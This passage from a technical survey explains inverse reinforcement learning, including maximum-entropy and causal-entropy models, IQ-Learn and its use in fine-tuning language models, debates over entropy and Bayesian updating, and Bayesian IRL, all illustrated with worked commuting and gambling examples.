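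Suppose roadworks close the motorway on half of all days, and the driver finds out only at the junction. With the earlier weight of 0.64 per two-mile stretch of motorway, V at the junction is ln 4.60 = 1.53 when the motorway is open and 0 when it is closed. Heading for the junction therefore has a soft Q-value of 0.76, against 0.64 for the direct road, and the driver heads for the junction 53 per cent of the time. The path formula gives 60 per cent. It also implies that the motorway is open on 82 per cent of the days when the driver heads for the junction, as though the driver knew about the closures in advance.

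A lucky record causes a different problem. A gambler who wins seven of ten gambles averages 0.8 per gamble, which no policy can match. Ziebart and colleagues note that the target is achievable if the learner also computes the expert's average from the known transition probabilities, which in effect replaces the recorded outcomes with expected ones.

Gleave and Toyer show that when demonstrations follow the transition probabilities, the update in step 6 is also the gradient of the likelihood of the expert's actions. This lets us replace θ·f with a neural network, although the feature-matching argument then no longer applies. With linear rewards, the fitted policy also has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any predictor that uses only the past.

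### Hovering helicopters and other tests

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics, random disturbances and a cost that is quadratic in the helicopter's state and controls. The recursion has a closed-form solution for such systems. They generated five suboptimal trajectories of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. They then learned a cost function from these trajectories, computed the optimal controller for it, and measured how that controller performed under the true cost.

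The controller did better than the demonstrations. A maximum-margin method did poorly, which Ziebart and colleagues attribute to the fact that no optimal trajectory for any cost function matched the demonstrated features.

Two guarantees support this result. First, the fitted random policy matches the demonstrator's average squares and products of the state and control variables, so its expected cost equals the demonstrator's under any quadratic cost. Second, the optimal controller for the learned cost is at least as good, because in this linear setting the random policy is that controller plus noise in the actions, and removing the noise can only reduce the average squared deviations.

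Neither guarantee makes the controller optimal under the true cost, and both depend on correct dynamics, accurate feature averages and a quadratic cost. The second also fails in other settings. Suppose the commuter who averages 1.4 stretches of motorway dislikes motorways and takes them out of habit. By the driver's own preferences, the fitted random policy does as well as the driver, but the best route under the learned weights is the motorway every day, which the driver would like less. The demonstrations in the experiment also favoured the method, because they came from an optimal controller with added noise.

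A pursuit game tests the causal model against the path formula more directly. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, where moves failed at random and each agent gained or lost by sharing a square with another. Ziebart and colleagues generated the behaviour by drawing a planning horizon at random and following the optimal policy for it, so the data did not come from either model. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better than the path formula did. But with several agents learning at once, the fitting problem is no longer convex, so the procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

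The causal model can also be extended to cases where the expert sees only part of the situation, such as a mechanic testing and replacing parts in a car that won't start. The features in this example were the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal model predicted the simulated mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

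### A different justification for the path formula

Snoswell and colleagues defend the 2008 formula. They minimise KL(P‖q), where q reflects only the starting state and transitions, and get exactly that formula even when outcomes are random, so in this sense it is not an approximation.

The minimisation keeps P close to the real transition probabilities but does not force P to obey them, so P can match the features partly by changing those probabilities. If P has to come from a real policy, the transition probabilities in P and q cancel and the divergence becomes −H(A‖S), so minimising it maximises causal entropy. The two approaches differ only in whether the solution may change the transition probabilities, which an expert cannot do.

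Their exact algorithm computes the path formula's expected feature counts with two sets of running totals. The forward total for a state adds up the weights of all partial paths that reach it at a given step, and the backward total adds up the weights of all the ways to continue. Multiplying the two and dividing by Z gives the probability of passing through that state at that step. To handle trips of different lengths, Snoswell and colleagues add a dummy state where finished trips stay with zero reward. This made the algorithm about ten times faster on a 16-state grid and about a hundred times faster on a larger one.

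The 16-state grid represents a frozen lake where the walker often slips, and even the optimal policy reaches the goal only about 82 per cent of the time. The exact algorithm's error fell with more demonstrations, but it reached zero only when Snoswell and colleagues kept just the successful episodes. A plausible reason is that the path formula treats outcomes as if the walker chose them, so it fits the data better once the unlucky episodes are removed. They compared only algorithms for the path formula, so their results do not show how the causal model would have done.

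Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) still use the formula in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* to infer an expert's goal from a single demonstration. They present it as the path distribution of an expert who maximises reward plus the entropy of each action, but that description is true in general only when transitions are deterministic.

### Learning soft Q-values directly

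Both the path model and the causal model require a full planning calculation after every change to the weights, which is slow in large problems and impossible if the transition probabilities are unknown. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), short for inverse soft-Q learning, avoids this calculation by learning the soft Q-values instead of the reward.

The method runs the recursion in reverse. Any table or neural network of Q-values determines V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), a policy π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and a reward

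r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

By construction, the policy is the soft-optimal one for that reward, so there is nothing left to plan. The learner chooses Q to maximise

E_expert[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is the starting state and the first average weights the expert's steps by their discount. The first term raises the implied reward of what the expert did. The second holds down the most that any policy could earn, counting its entropy. The function φ limits the size of the rewards, for example by subtracting a multiple of r². Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q, so it has no lower peaks to get stuck on, although a neural network's parameters do not inherit this property.

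A learner can use recorded transitions instead of the transition probabilities, either from the demonstrations alone or also from its own experience. When outcomes are random, the penalty on r² requires averaging V(s′) over the possible next states before squaring. If the learner uses a single recorded next state instead, it also penalises the variance of V(s′) across outcomes.

IQ-Learn matched or nearly matched the expert's score in simulated robot tasks with one expert demonstration each. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while the best of three other methods scored 645. With 20 demonstrations on Atari games, it reached the expert's level on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout.

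The learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on a hopping-robot task, but they may not work elsewhere, because Garg and colleagues warn that they depend on the environment's dynamics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) identifies a deeper ambiguity. Adding any bounded function c(s) to all the Q-values in each state leaves the policy unchanged, along with every part of the objective except the penalty, but changes the implied reward by c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. The data determine the policy, but determining the reward requires something more, such as the penalty or a rule that fixes the reward of one action in every state.

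### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The transition isn't random, so the path formula and the causal model coincide. IQ-Learn is still useful here because it links each choice to what follows.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that IQ-Learn with a squared penalty amounts to minimising

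−ln π(a | s) + λ (V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γV(s′))²,

averaged over the training text. The first term is the standard objective for predicting the next token, and λ = 0 leaves only that. The bracket is the implied reward. Keeping it small makes the log probability of each token match the change in value from one state to the next.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on summarising, translation and school mathematics problems. Compared with standard training, IQ-Learn improved task scores slightly and the variety of the generated text more. Training was modestly slower, with each update taking 4 per cent longer on the smallest T5 model and 31 per cent longer on the largest. Generating fresh text during training took much longer and improved variety but hardly changed the scores. They suggest that such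 practice helps less here than in robotics because a model cannot take back a token once written. They had not yet tested whether the extra variety helps in later stages of training.

For a version of IQ-Learn that trained partly on its own output, the rank correlation between the implied rewards and standard scores of text quality was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. For models with standard training, it was between −0.05 and 0.04.

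Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, nevertheless argue that standard fine-tuning already learns a reward. With no discounting and no penalty, the IQ-Learn objective for one text is

Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) − V(s₀) = Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) = Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

taking V to be 0 at the end of the text. This is the standard objective, so the scores that a fine-tuned model assigns to possible next tokens are soft Q-values.

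The equivalence is correct, but it is no evidence that the model has captured what the writers of the training text valued, because every policy, even a badly trained model's, is soft-optimal for the reward ln π(a | s). Standard training also leaves V free to shift from state to state, which may be why the implied rewards in the earlier experiment barely correlated with quality.

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing two stages of the same training run. Their reward for a token is its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. In one example, they altered a correct solution about overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward was low at the wrong digit. They used these rewards to train four models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the same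 100,000 prompts used for fine-tuning. These models consistently beat the fine-tuned ones on four tests of following instructions, and matched or beat models trained with other methods that learn only from demonstrations.

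## Is the maximum-entropy distribution a Bayesian posterior?

The maximum-entropy distribution is not a Bayesian posterior. It describes how much the expert's behaviour varies, and its reward weights are a maximum-likelihood estimate with no indication of how far off they might be. Several results connect maximum entropy with Bayesian inference, but none shows that the fitted distribution represents the learner's uncertainty about the expert.

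### Seven trips in ten

Suppose a driver at the junction takes the motorway on 7 of 10 trips, and the only feature counts motorway trips. The maximum-entropy policy takes the motorway with probability 0.7, because no other policy matches the observed average. If the driver takes the motorway on 700 of 1,000 trips, the fitted policy is the same.

A Bayesian treats the driver's motorway probability p as an unknown number. With a uniform prior, the posterior after ten trips is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³ and has a mean of 8/12.

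| Record | Maximum-entropy policy | Posterior mean of p | Posterior standard deviation of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 trips | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.131 |
| 700 of 1,000 trips | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.014 |

The two approaches nearly agree about the next trip but not about longer runs. Under the fitted policy, the chance that the driver takes the motorway on all of the next ten trips is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. The Bayesian puts it at 5.5 per cent after the short record, because p might well be 0.8 or 0.9, and at 2.9 per cent after the long one. More data reduces the uncertainty about p but not the variability of the driver's trips.

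### Allowing for error in the averages

An average over ten trips is only approximate, so a learner may require the model to match it to within a tolerance ε. The maximum-entropy policy is then the most even one in the permitted range. With ε = 0.1, the motorway probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

Dudík and Schapire's result implies that the tolerance acts as a penalty of ε|θ| on the average log-likelihood. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) point out that this makes the fit a maximum a posteriori estimate, the highest point of a posterior. For m demonstrations, the matching prior on the weight θ is proportional to exp(−mε|θ|). The shape of the penalty depends on how the learner measures the error in the averages. Chen and Ziebart (2013) use either absolute or squared differences in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

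The Bayesian interpretation is weaker than it sounds, partly because the learner keeps only the peak of the posterior and discards its width. The implied prior also depends on the number of trips, although a belief held before seeing the data should not depend on how much data will arrive. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so a tolerance of 0.1 for ten trips corresponds to 0.01 for a thousand. The prior is then exp(−|θ|) for ten trips and exp(−10|θ|) for a thousand.

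### The safest forecast

A better justification for the fitted policy comes from a game. A forecaster announces a probability for each action in each situation. An opponent then chooses how the expert behaves, subject only to the known transition probabilities and the feature averages. The forecaster's log-loss is the sum of −ln(probability) over the actions the expert takes. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) show that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimizes the largest possible expected loss. They extend a result that Grünwald and Dawid proved for single predictions in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004).

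The soft Bellman recursion gives a short proof. Under the fitted policy, the loss on one action is

−ln π(a | s) = V(s) − Q(s, a) = V(s) − θ·f(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Summing the forecaster's loss over a trip and averaging it over the expert's behaviour cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves E[V(s₁)] − θ·f̃, where s₁ is the starting state. The expected loss is therefore the same whichever permitted behaviour the opponent chooses. If the expert follows the fitted policy, any other forecast has a higher expected loss, and the difference is the KL divergence between the fitted policy and that forecast.

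The commute shows the trade-off. When a driver averages 1.4 motorway stretches per trip, the maximum-entropy distribution's loss is 1.87 − 0.64 × 1.4 = 0.97 per trip. The loss is the same whether, in ten trips, the driver takes the motorway five times, the direct route four times and the back streets once, or the motorway seven times and the back streets three times. A forecaster who predicts the first driver's exact proportions would lose only 0.94 per trip on that driver, but 1.18 on the second.

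Researchers call this "robust Bayes" because the fitted policy is the best forecast for a Bayesian who holds the least favourable belief that the averages permit. The learner need not hold that belief. Chen and Ziebart prove the corresponding theorem for a known policy in an unknown environment by exchanging the order in which the two players move.

The guarantee also assumes the averages are exact. If the driver who took the motorway on 7 of 10 trips really chooses it half the time, the expected loss per trip is 0.78, above the guaranteed 0.61.

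### A different loss gives a different entropy

Log-loss punishes a forecaster without limit for calling something impossible that then happens. A milder measure is the Brier score, half the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

½ Σ (1{b = a} − π(b | s))²,

where a is the action the expert took, the sum runs over all available actions b, and 1{b = a} is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others.

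Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, prove that the policy with the smallest worst-case Brier score maximises a different quantity, a form of Tsallis entropy:

W(π) = ½ E[Σ (1 − π(aₜ | sₜ))],

with later steps discounted. The solution is a "sparsemax" policy. It subtracts a threshold from the scaled Q-values and gives zero probability to any action that falls below it, whereas the exponential formula always leaves every action some probability.

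To compare the two on the commute, treat the choice of route as a single decision.

| Average motorway stretches | Entropy | Back streets | Direct | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Ordinary | 0.154 | 0.292 | 0.554 |
| 1.4 | Tsallis | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| 1.8 | Ordinary | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.826 |
| 1.8 | Tsallis | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

A driver who takes the motorway nine times and the back streets once also averages 1.8. The Tsallis forecast has an infinite log-loss for this driver, but its Brier score on the day the driver takes the back streets is only 0.84. Lee and colleagues regard the zero probabilities as an advantage when there are many actions that no expert would take, because an exponential policy spreads noticeable probability over them.

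So the "least committed" distribution depends on how we score forecasts, whereas the prior and the likelihood completely determine a Bayesian posterior. The loss matters only afterwards, when someone acts on the posterior.

### Does entropy updating include Bayes' rule?

A longer-running dispute is over whether entropy provides a general way to revise beliefs. Jaynes's original method assigns probabilities from scratch. A later version starts from any prior and updates it to the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among those that fit the new information. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, argue that Bayes' rule is a special case of this method, a result they credit to Williams. Caticha (2021) still defends this view in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*.

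*Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (Giffin and Caticha, 2007) gives the full derivation, which starts from a joint distribution over hypotheses and data. Observing the data adds the constraint that all the probability must lie on the observed data. The KL divergence from the old joint distribution splits into a part for the data and a part for the hypotheses given the data. The observation fixes the first part, and keeping the old conditional probabilities reduces the second to zero. The new probability of each hypothesis is therefore its old probability given the observed data, which is Bayes' rule.

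We can check this on the driver who minds either time or distance, with a prior of 1/2 for each. Before the trip, the probability that the driver minds time and takes the motorway route is 0.43, and the probability that the driver minds distance and takes that route is 0.125. After the driver takes the motorway route, the closest permitted distribution keeps these two probabilities in the same ratio, so the time hypothesis gets 78 per cent, as before. The KL divergence of this distribution from the prior is 0.59. An even split between the hypotheses would raise the divergence to 0.77.

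The argument is sound for observed data. But maximum-entropy IRL starts from a distribution over paths and contains no alternative hypotheses about the driver, so it produces another distribution over paths. A learner who wants a distribution over unknown facts has to include them in the starting distribution, as Bayesian IRL does with rewards and the maximum-entropy expert prior does with hidden contexts.

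Caticha and Giffin also argue that only the ordinary logarithmic entropy is suitable for updating. They require that inferences about independent systems come out the same whether we treat the systems separately or together. This narrows the options to a family of entropies indexed by one number, which must be the same for all systems. They choose that number on empirical rather than logical grounds, citing the success of ordinary entropy in thermal physics. Their argument does not contradict the Tsallis result, because Lee and colleagues use Tsallis entropy to choose a forecast under a particular score and make no claim about updating beliefs.

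### The case for a conflict

The opposing argument concerns averages instead of observed outcomes. Friedman and Shimony published it in 1971, using a physical system with several energy levels as their example. Friedman restated it in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973). The example of the three routes to work is enough to illustrate the argument here.

Someone who knows nothing about a driver gives each route a probability of 1/3. Suppose this person expects to learn the driver's average number of motorway stretches tomorrow, and will then apply maximum entropy. With x = exp(θ), the probability of the direct route will be

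x / (1 + x + x²) = 1 / (1/x + 1 + x).

This is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when the average is exactly 1. It falls to 0.292 when the average is 1.4 and to 0.147 when the average is 1.8.

A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, each weighted by its chance. If those later probabilities never exceed 1/3, they can average 1/3 only if they are certain to be 1/3. The person must therefore already be sure that the driver's average will be 1, despite knowing nothing about the driver.

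Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that the results demonstrate consistency with Bayes' rule. By Friedman's account, they argued that "the average is 1" and "I have no reason to prefer any route" lead to the same distribution because the two statements are equivalent. Friedman answers that the first statement expresses knowledge and the second expresses ignorance, and that equating them assumes the principle under dispute. Friedman is right, because a person who knows that the average is 1 should reject a report that it is 1.4, while a person who knows nothing has no reason to.

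Giffin and Caticha offer a different defence. They treat a constraint as information about which beliefs are now acceptable, and the user has to decide whether it still applies when more information arrives. In their example, a factory makes loaded dice that, on average, show a two twice as often as a five. A customer who buys one die and tosses it should let the tosses override the factory average. An engineer who samples dice from the whole factory should still require the final answer to satisfy that average.

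Suppose a taxi firm's drivers take the motorway on 20, 50 or 80 per cent of trips, each type is equally likely at first, and the firm reports an average of 60 per cent. We then see one driver take the motorway three times in a row. If we apply the average first and then the trips, this driver's expected rate is 76 per cent. If we apply both at once, the expected rate has to be 60 per cent, whatever the driver did. For an individual driver, the first answer is correct.

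This defence explains why different orders of updating give different answers, but the entropy formula does not determine which order to use. The defence also does not answer Friedman's argument if learning the average is an ordinary event to which the person could have assigned a probability beforehand.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, traces the problem to an earlier step, the rule that turns data into a constraint. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the recorded average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory, shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities, and concludes that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes' rule depends crucially on the constraint rule. For the ten trips, the usual rule gives a motorway probability of 0.7, and allowing a tolerance of 0.1 gives 0.6. Treating the trips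 as data about an unknown rate instead gives a posterior distribution over that rate, with a mean of 0.667.

### Conditioning on optimality

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the path formula from Bayes' rule. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step of a decision process for whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is exp(r(s, a)), so rewards must be zero or negative. Conditioning on a yes at every step weights each path by the probability of its transitions times exp(its total reward), which is the 2008 path formula.

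In the commute example, the three routes have equal prior probabilities. Subtracting 1.28 from each route's fitted total, so that none is positive, leaves 0 for the motorway route, −0.64 for the direct route and −1.28 for the back streets. The probabilities that a trip is "optimal" are then 1, 0.53 and 0.28. Bayes' rule gives posterior probabilities of 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, which match the fitted distribution exactly.

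So the formula is a posterior over the paths of an imaginary driver who starts without preferences, conditional on an event that nobody observed. The calculation treats both the reward and the map as known.

The same reading explains why the formula gives credit for luck. If we hear that a gamble went well, we should infer that the gambler probably won. Conditioning on success applies the same inference to future outcomes. Levine warns that a policy built this way is risk-seeking, and removes the problem by holding the transition probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy to approximate the posterior as closely as possible. This leads back to the soft Bellman recursion.

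### Acting on the wrong posterior

Confusing the two kinds of posterior does practical harm when an agent has to learn by trial and error. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) demonstrates this with a problem that has one state and N actions. One action is known to give a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and both possibilities are equally likely. The rest give 0.999. Trying the unknown action once reveals which reward it always gives.

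Soft Q-learning applies the soft Bellman recursion to estimated rewards, so it uses only the unknown action's average value, which is 0. With 100 actions and β = 1, the probabilities it assigns to actions are very different from their true probabilities of being the best action.

| Action | Probability that it is best | Soft Q-learning's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Pays 2 or −2 | 50% | 0.4% |
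| The other 98 together | 0% | 98.6% |

At these rates, the agent takes about 270 attempts on average to try the unknown action. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure regret, the reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start. The best strategy tries the unknown action immediately. Its regret is 0 if the action's reward is 2 and 3 if the reward is −2, for an average of 1.5. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, draws one of the two possibilities at random each time and acts as if it were true, until it learns which one is. Its average regret is 2. The regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to N at the best setting of β, and typically exponentially at other settings.

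O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that such methods often work very well when exploration is not the bottleneck. They propose a fix, K-learning, which scores an action by the logarithm of the average of exp(βQ) over the agent's posterior for Q. With β = 5 and 100 actions, K-learning gives the unknown action a probability of 43 per cent, compared with 0.007 per cent under soft Q-learning. K-learning's regret on this problem is at most 2.2.

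With β = 1, the unknown action scores ln cosh(2), or about 1.32. The path formula gave the same credit to a gamble with these prizes, which was a mistake because each gamble was a fresh coin toss. The unknown action has the same outcome every time, so an agent that discovers a good outcome can keep getting it by repeating the action, and a bonus for trying makes sense.

### The probability that an action is optimal

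*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the imaginary optimality variable with a real unknown: whether the optimal policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The probability of this event depends on the agent's beliefs about the world.

Their example is a chain of L states. At each state before the last, the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Only two plans could be optimal, leaving at once or going all the way to the last state.

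| Method | Chance of moving right at the first state | Chance at later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 1/2 | 1/2 | At least of order 2ᴸ |
| Probability that the action is best, judged separately at each state | 1/2 | 1/2 | At least of order 2ᴸ |
| Probability that the action is best, given that the optimal policy leads here | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Posterior sampling | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 2 |

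The second method uses correct posterior probabilities and still fails. With 20 states, it reaches the end about once in 524,000 episodes, because it makes a new choice at every step and usually leaves partway, which is not optimal in either world. The third method avoids this by conditioning on how the agent reached its current state. An optimal agent would be in the middle of the chain only if the last state gives a reward of 1, so it should continue. Posterior sampling achieves the same consistency by keeping one sampled hypothesis for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the state and action visits under posterior sampling, averaged over the samples, equal the probabilities they define.

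Exact calculation of these probabilities is usually infeasible, so they introduce an approximation, VAPOR. Let λ(s, a) be the probability of reaching state s and taking action a. VAPOR chooses the λ that maximises

Σ λ(s, a) (E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 ln λ(s, a))),

where σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward. The second term is a kind of entropy bonus, but one that shrinks as the agent learns. When σ reaches zero everywhere, nothing is left but the expected reward. On the chain, VAPOR heads straight for the last state in the first episode.

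When the transition probabilities are unknown, Tarbouriech and colleagues replace them with their average and increase σ to compensate. They prove that if the priors are independent across states and actions, VAPOR's average regret over T steps grows roughly as L√(SAT), for S states, A actions and episodes of length L. This is within a factor of √L of the best possible rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

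In the DeepSea test, where only an unbroken run of moves to the right reaches the reward, VAPOR learned faster than posterior sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. A simplified version for neural networks, tested on 57 Atari games, matched the peak score of a standard agent with about half as much play, and that of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus with about two-thirds as much. These scores show that randomising more where the agent knows less helps it learn, but they do not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. The direct check of accuracy used random 10-by-10 grids, where VAPOR's visits to each cell looked similar to the average over 1,000 posterior samples.

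## How does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning give a posterior over rewards and policies?

Bayesian IRL treats the expert's reward function as unknown and applies Bayes' rule to infer it. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same type of expert model.

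### The basic model

Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior P(R) over reward functions. They assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so each action is independent of the others once the reward and the current state are known. An expert who is still exploring, or whose habits change halfway through the record, breaks these assumptions. For a record D of states and actions, the likelihood is

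P(D | R) = Π exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(sᵢ, b; R)),

where Q* is the Q-value under the optimal policy for R. The posterior is

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

Unlike P(D), the sum over actions b depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir fold these sums into a single constant, which hides the dependence. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, take the formula literally and call it ad hoc. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the sums out.

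Leaving out the sums would be a serious error. When the commuter takes the motorway route, the two chosen actions have Q-values of −8 and −4 if the commuter minds time, and −6 and −4 if the commuter minds distance. Without the sums, the time hypothesis would have a posterior probability of 12 per cent instead of 78, only because its rewards are more negative.

The prior can express what we know about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when we know nothing, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero. For tasks with a few goal states, they suggest a beta prior, which favours rewards near either end of the range.

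Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect experts. One had not finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The reward estimates and resulting policies were substantially better than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though neither expert chose actions by the formula the method assumes.

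### Why known transition probabilities cancel

The full probability of a record also includes the transitions:

P(D | R) = P(s₁) Π π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ) Π P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

where π_R is the expert's policy under reward R. If the transition probabilities are known and do not depend on R, they multiply every hypothesis's likelihood by the same number. That number also multiplies P(D), so it cancels. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove this for any prior over rewards and policies, as long as the expert's actions depend only on the current state.

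Luck therefore does not count as evidence about preferences. If two people accept the same gamble and only one wins, we learn the same thing about what each of them wants. With the path formula, we would draw different conclusions about them, because the formula scores the outcome as well as the choice.

The transition probabilities still affect the posterior through Q*, since an action's value depends on where it is likely to lead. If these probabilities are unknown, the outcomes become informative again, because they help determine what the expert could have expected. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014) extend probabilistic IRL to this case, but find only the most probable explanation to keep the computation manageable. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes how to infer the transition probabilities together with the reward.

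### From rewards to policies

Suppose we watch the commuter make three choices. On Monday, the commuter heads for the junction and then takes the motorway. On Tuesday, the commuter takes the direct road. The two candidate rewards are again time, with weights (−1, −2), and distance, with weights (−1, −1). Each has a prior probability of 1/2, and β = 1.

| Observed action | Probability if the driver minds time | Probability if the driver minds distance | Posterior probability of time |
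|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the junction | 0.88 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Takes the motorway | 0.98 | 0.50 | 78% |
| Takes the direct road | 0.12 | 0.50 | 45% |

Each reward implies one policy, so the posterior over rewards is also a posterior over policies. There is a 45 per cent chance that the driver heads for the junction 88 per cent of the time, and a 55 per cent chance that the driver tosses a coin at every fork. Averaging the policies gives a forecast of the next action:

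P(a | s, D) = Σ P(R | D) π_R(a | s).

On Wednesday, the driver will head for the junction with probability 0.45 × 0.88 + 0.55 × 0.50, or 67 per cent. If the driver does, the probability of the time hypothesis rises to 59 per cent, and the forecast probability of taking the motorway is 79 per cent.

Several rewards can imply the same policy, as with the driver who minds distance and the driver whose reward is zero everywhere. We can therefore be sure how an expert will behave on familiar roads but unsure which reward explains that behavior.

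The distribution over policies also shows where another demonstration might help. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and computes the posterior probability that the expert's chance of taking each action lies in each interval. The learner then asks for demonstrations in states where the entropy of this distribution is high. The entropy does not depend on how far apart the hypotheses' action probabilities are once they fall in different intervals. With ten intervals, home and the junction therefore get the same score, although the two hypotheses differ more at the junction (0.98 against 0.50) than at home (0.88 against 0.50).

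### Optimal and soft Q-values

The likelihood can also use the soft Q-values from maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this as one of three standard expert models, alongside perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality. The two noisy models, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality, differ in what the expert expects to happen after the current choice.

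If a later fork has options worth 0 and −1, an expert with β = 1 will choose the better option 73 per cent of the time.

| How the expert values the fork now | Value |
|---|---|
| By its best option (optimal Q-values) | 0 |
| By the average result of the noisy choice | −0.27 |
| By that average plus the entropy of the choice (soft Q-values) | 0.31 |

A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes but plans as if it will make no more after the current one. An expert with soft Q-values anticipates later mistakes, but the entropy bonus more than makes up for them, so the expert values the fork above its best option. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) compares soft Q-values to SARSA, a learning algorithm that evaluates the policy the agent follows. The analogy is incomplete because standard SARSA leaves out the entropy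 and so gives the middle value.

Skalse and Abate justify soft Q-values with an example about trains. A traveller who might miss a connection may prefer a slower direct train, even if an optimal traveller would change trains. Whether soft Q-values predict this preference depends on how the modeller counts actions. If the traveller on the direct train has two harmless actions that lead to the same place, the direct train gets an entropy bonus of 0.69. If missing the connection reduces the reward by 1, the connection gets 0.31, so the model gives the direct train a higher value. If the traveller has only one action on the direct train, its bonus is 0 and the model gives the connection a higher value.

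Economists explain the same choice rule differently. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that it also arises when random shocks from a Gumbel distribution affect the value of each action. The apparent mistakes are then sensible responses to circumstances that the observer cannot see. The bonus also makes sense under this explanation, because a driver who will learn at the junction which road is better that day gains from having a choice.

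The two likelihoods can differ sharply. If the direct road is worth 0 and the junction leads to ten streets worth −1 each, a Boltzmann-rational driver heads for the junction 27 per cent of the time, and a driver with soft Q-values 79 per cent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out more generally that an expert who maximises causal entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability. A Boltzmann-rational expert, by contrast, always gives the best action the highest probability.

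On the ordinary commute, the choice between soft and optimal Q-values makes little difference. After the three actions, the time hypothesis has a probability of 48 per cent under soft Q-values and 45 per cent under optimal ones. The navigation paper found that on an open grid the two kinds of Q-value differed greatly in size, but both policies produced good paths to the goal. The choice is more likely to matter when some actions leave many more good options open than others.

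### When the expert's reliability is unknown

The posterior depends heavily on β. Given the same three actions, the probability that the driver minds time is 58 per cent if β = 0.5 and 12 per cent if β = 2. It is lower at β = 2 because a driver that reliable who minds time would almost never take the direct road.

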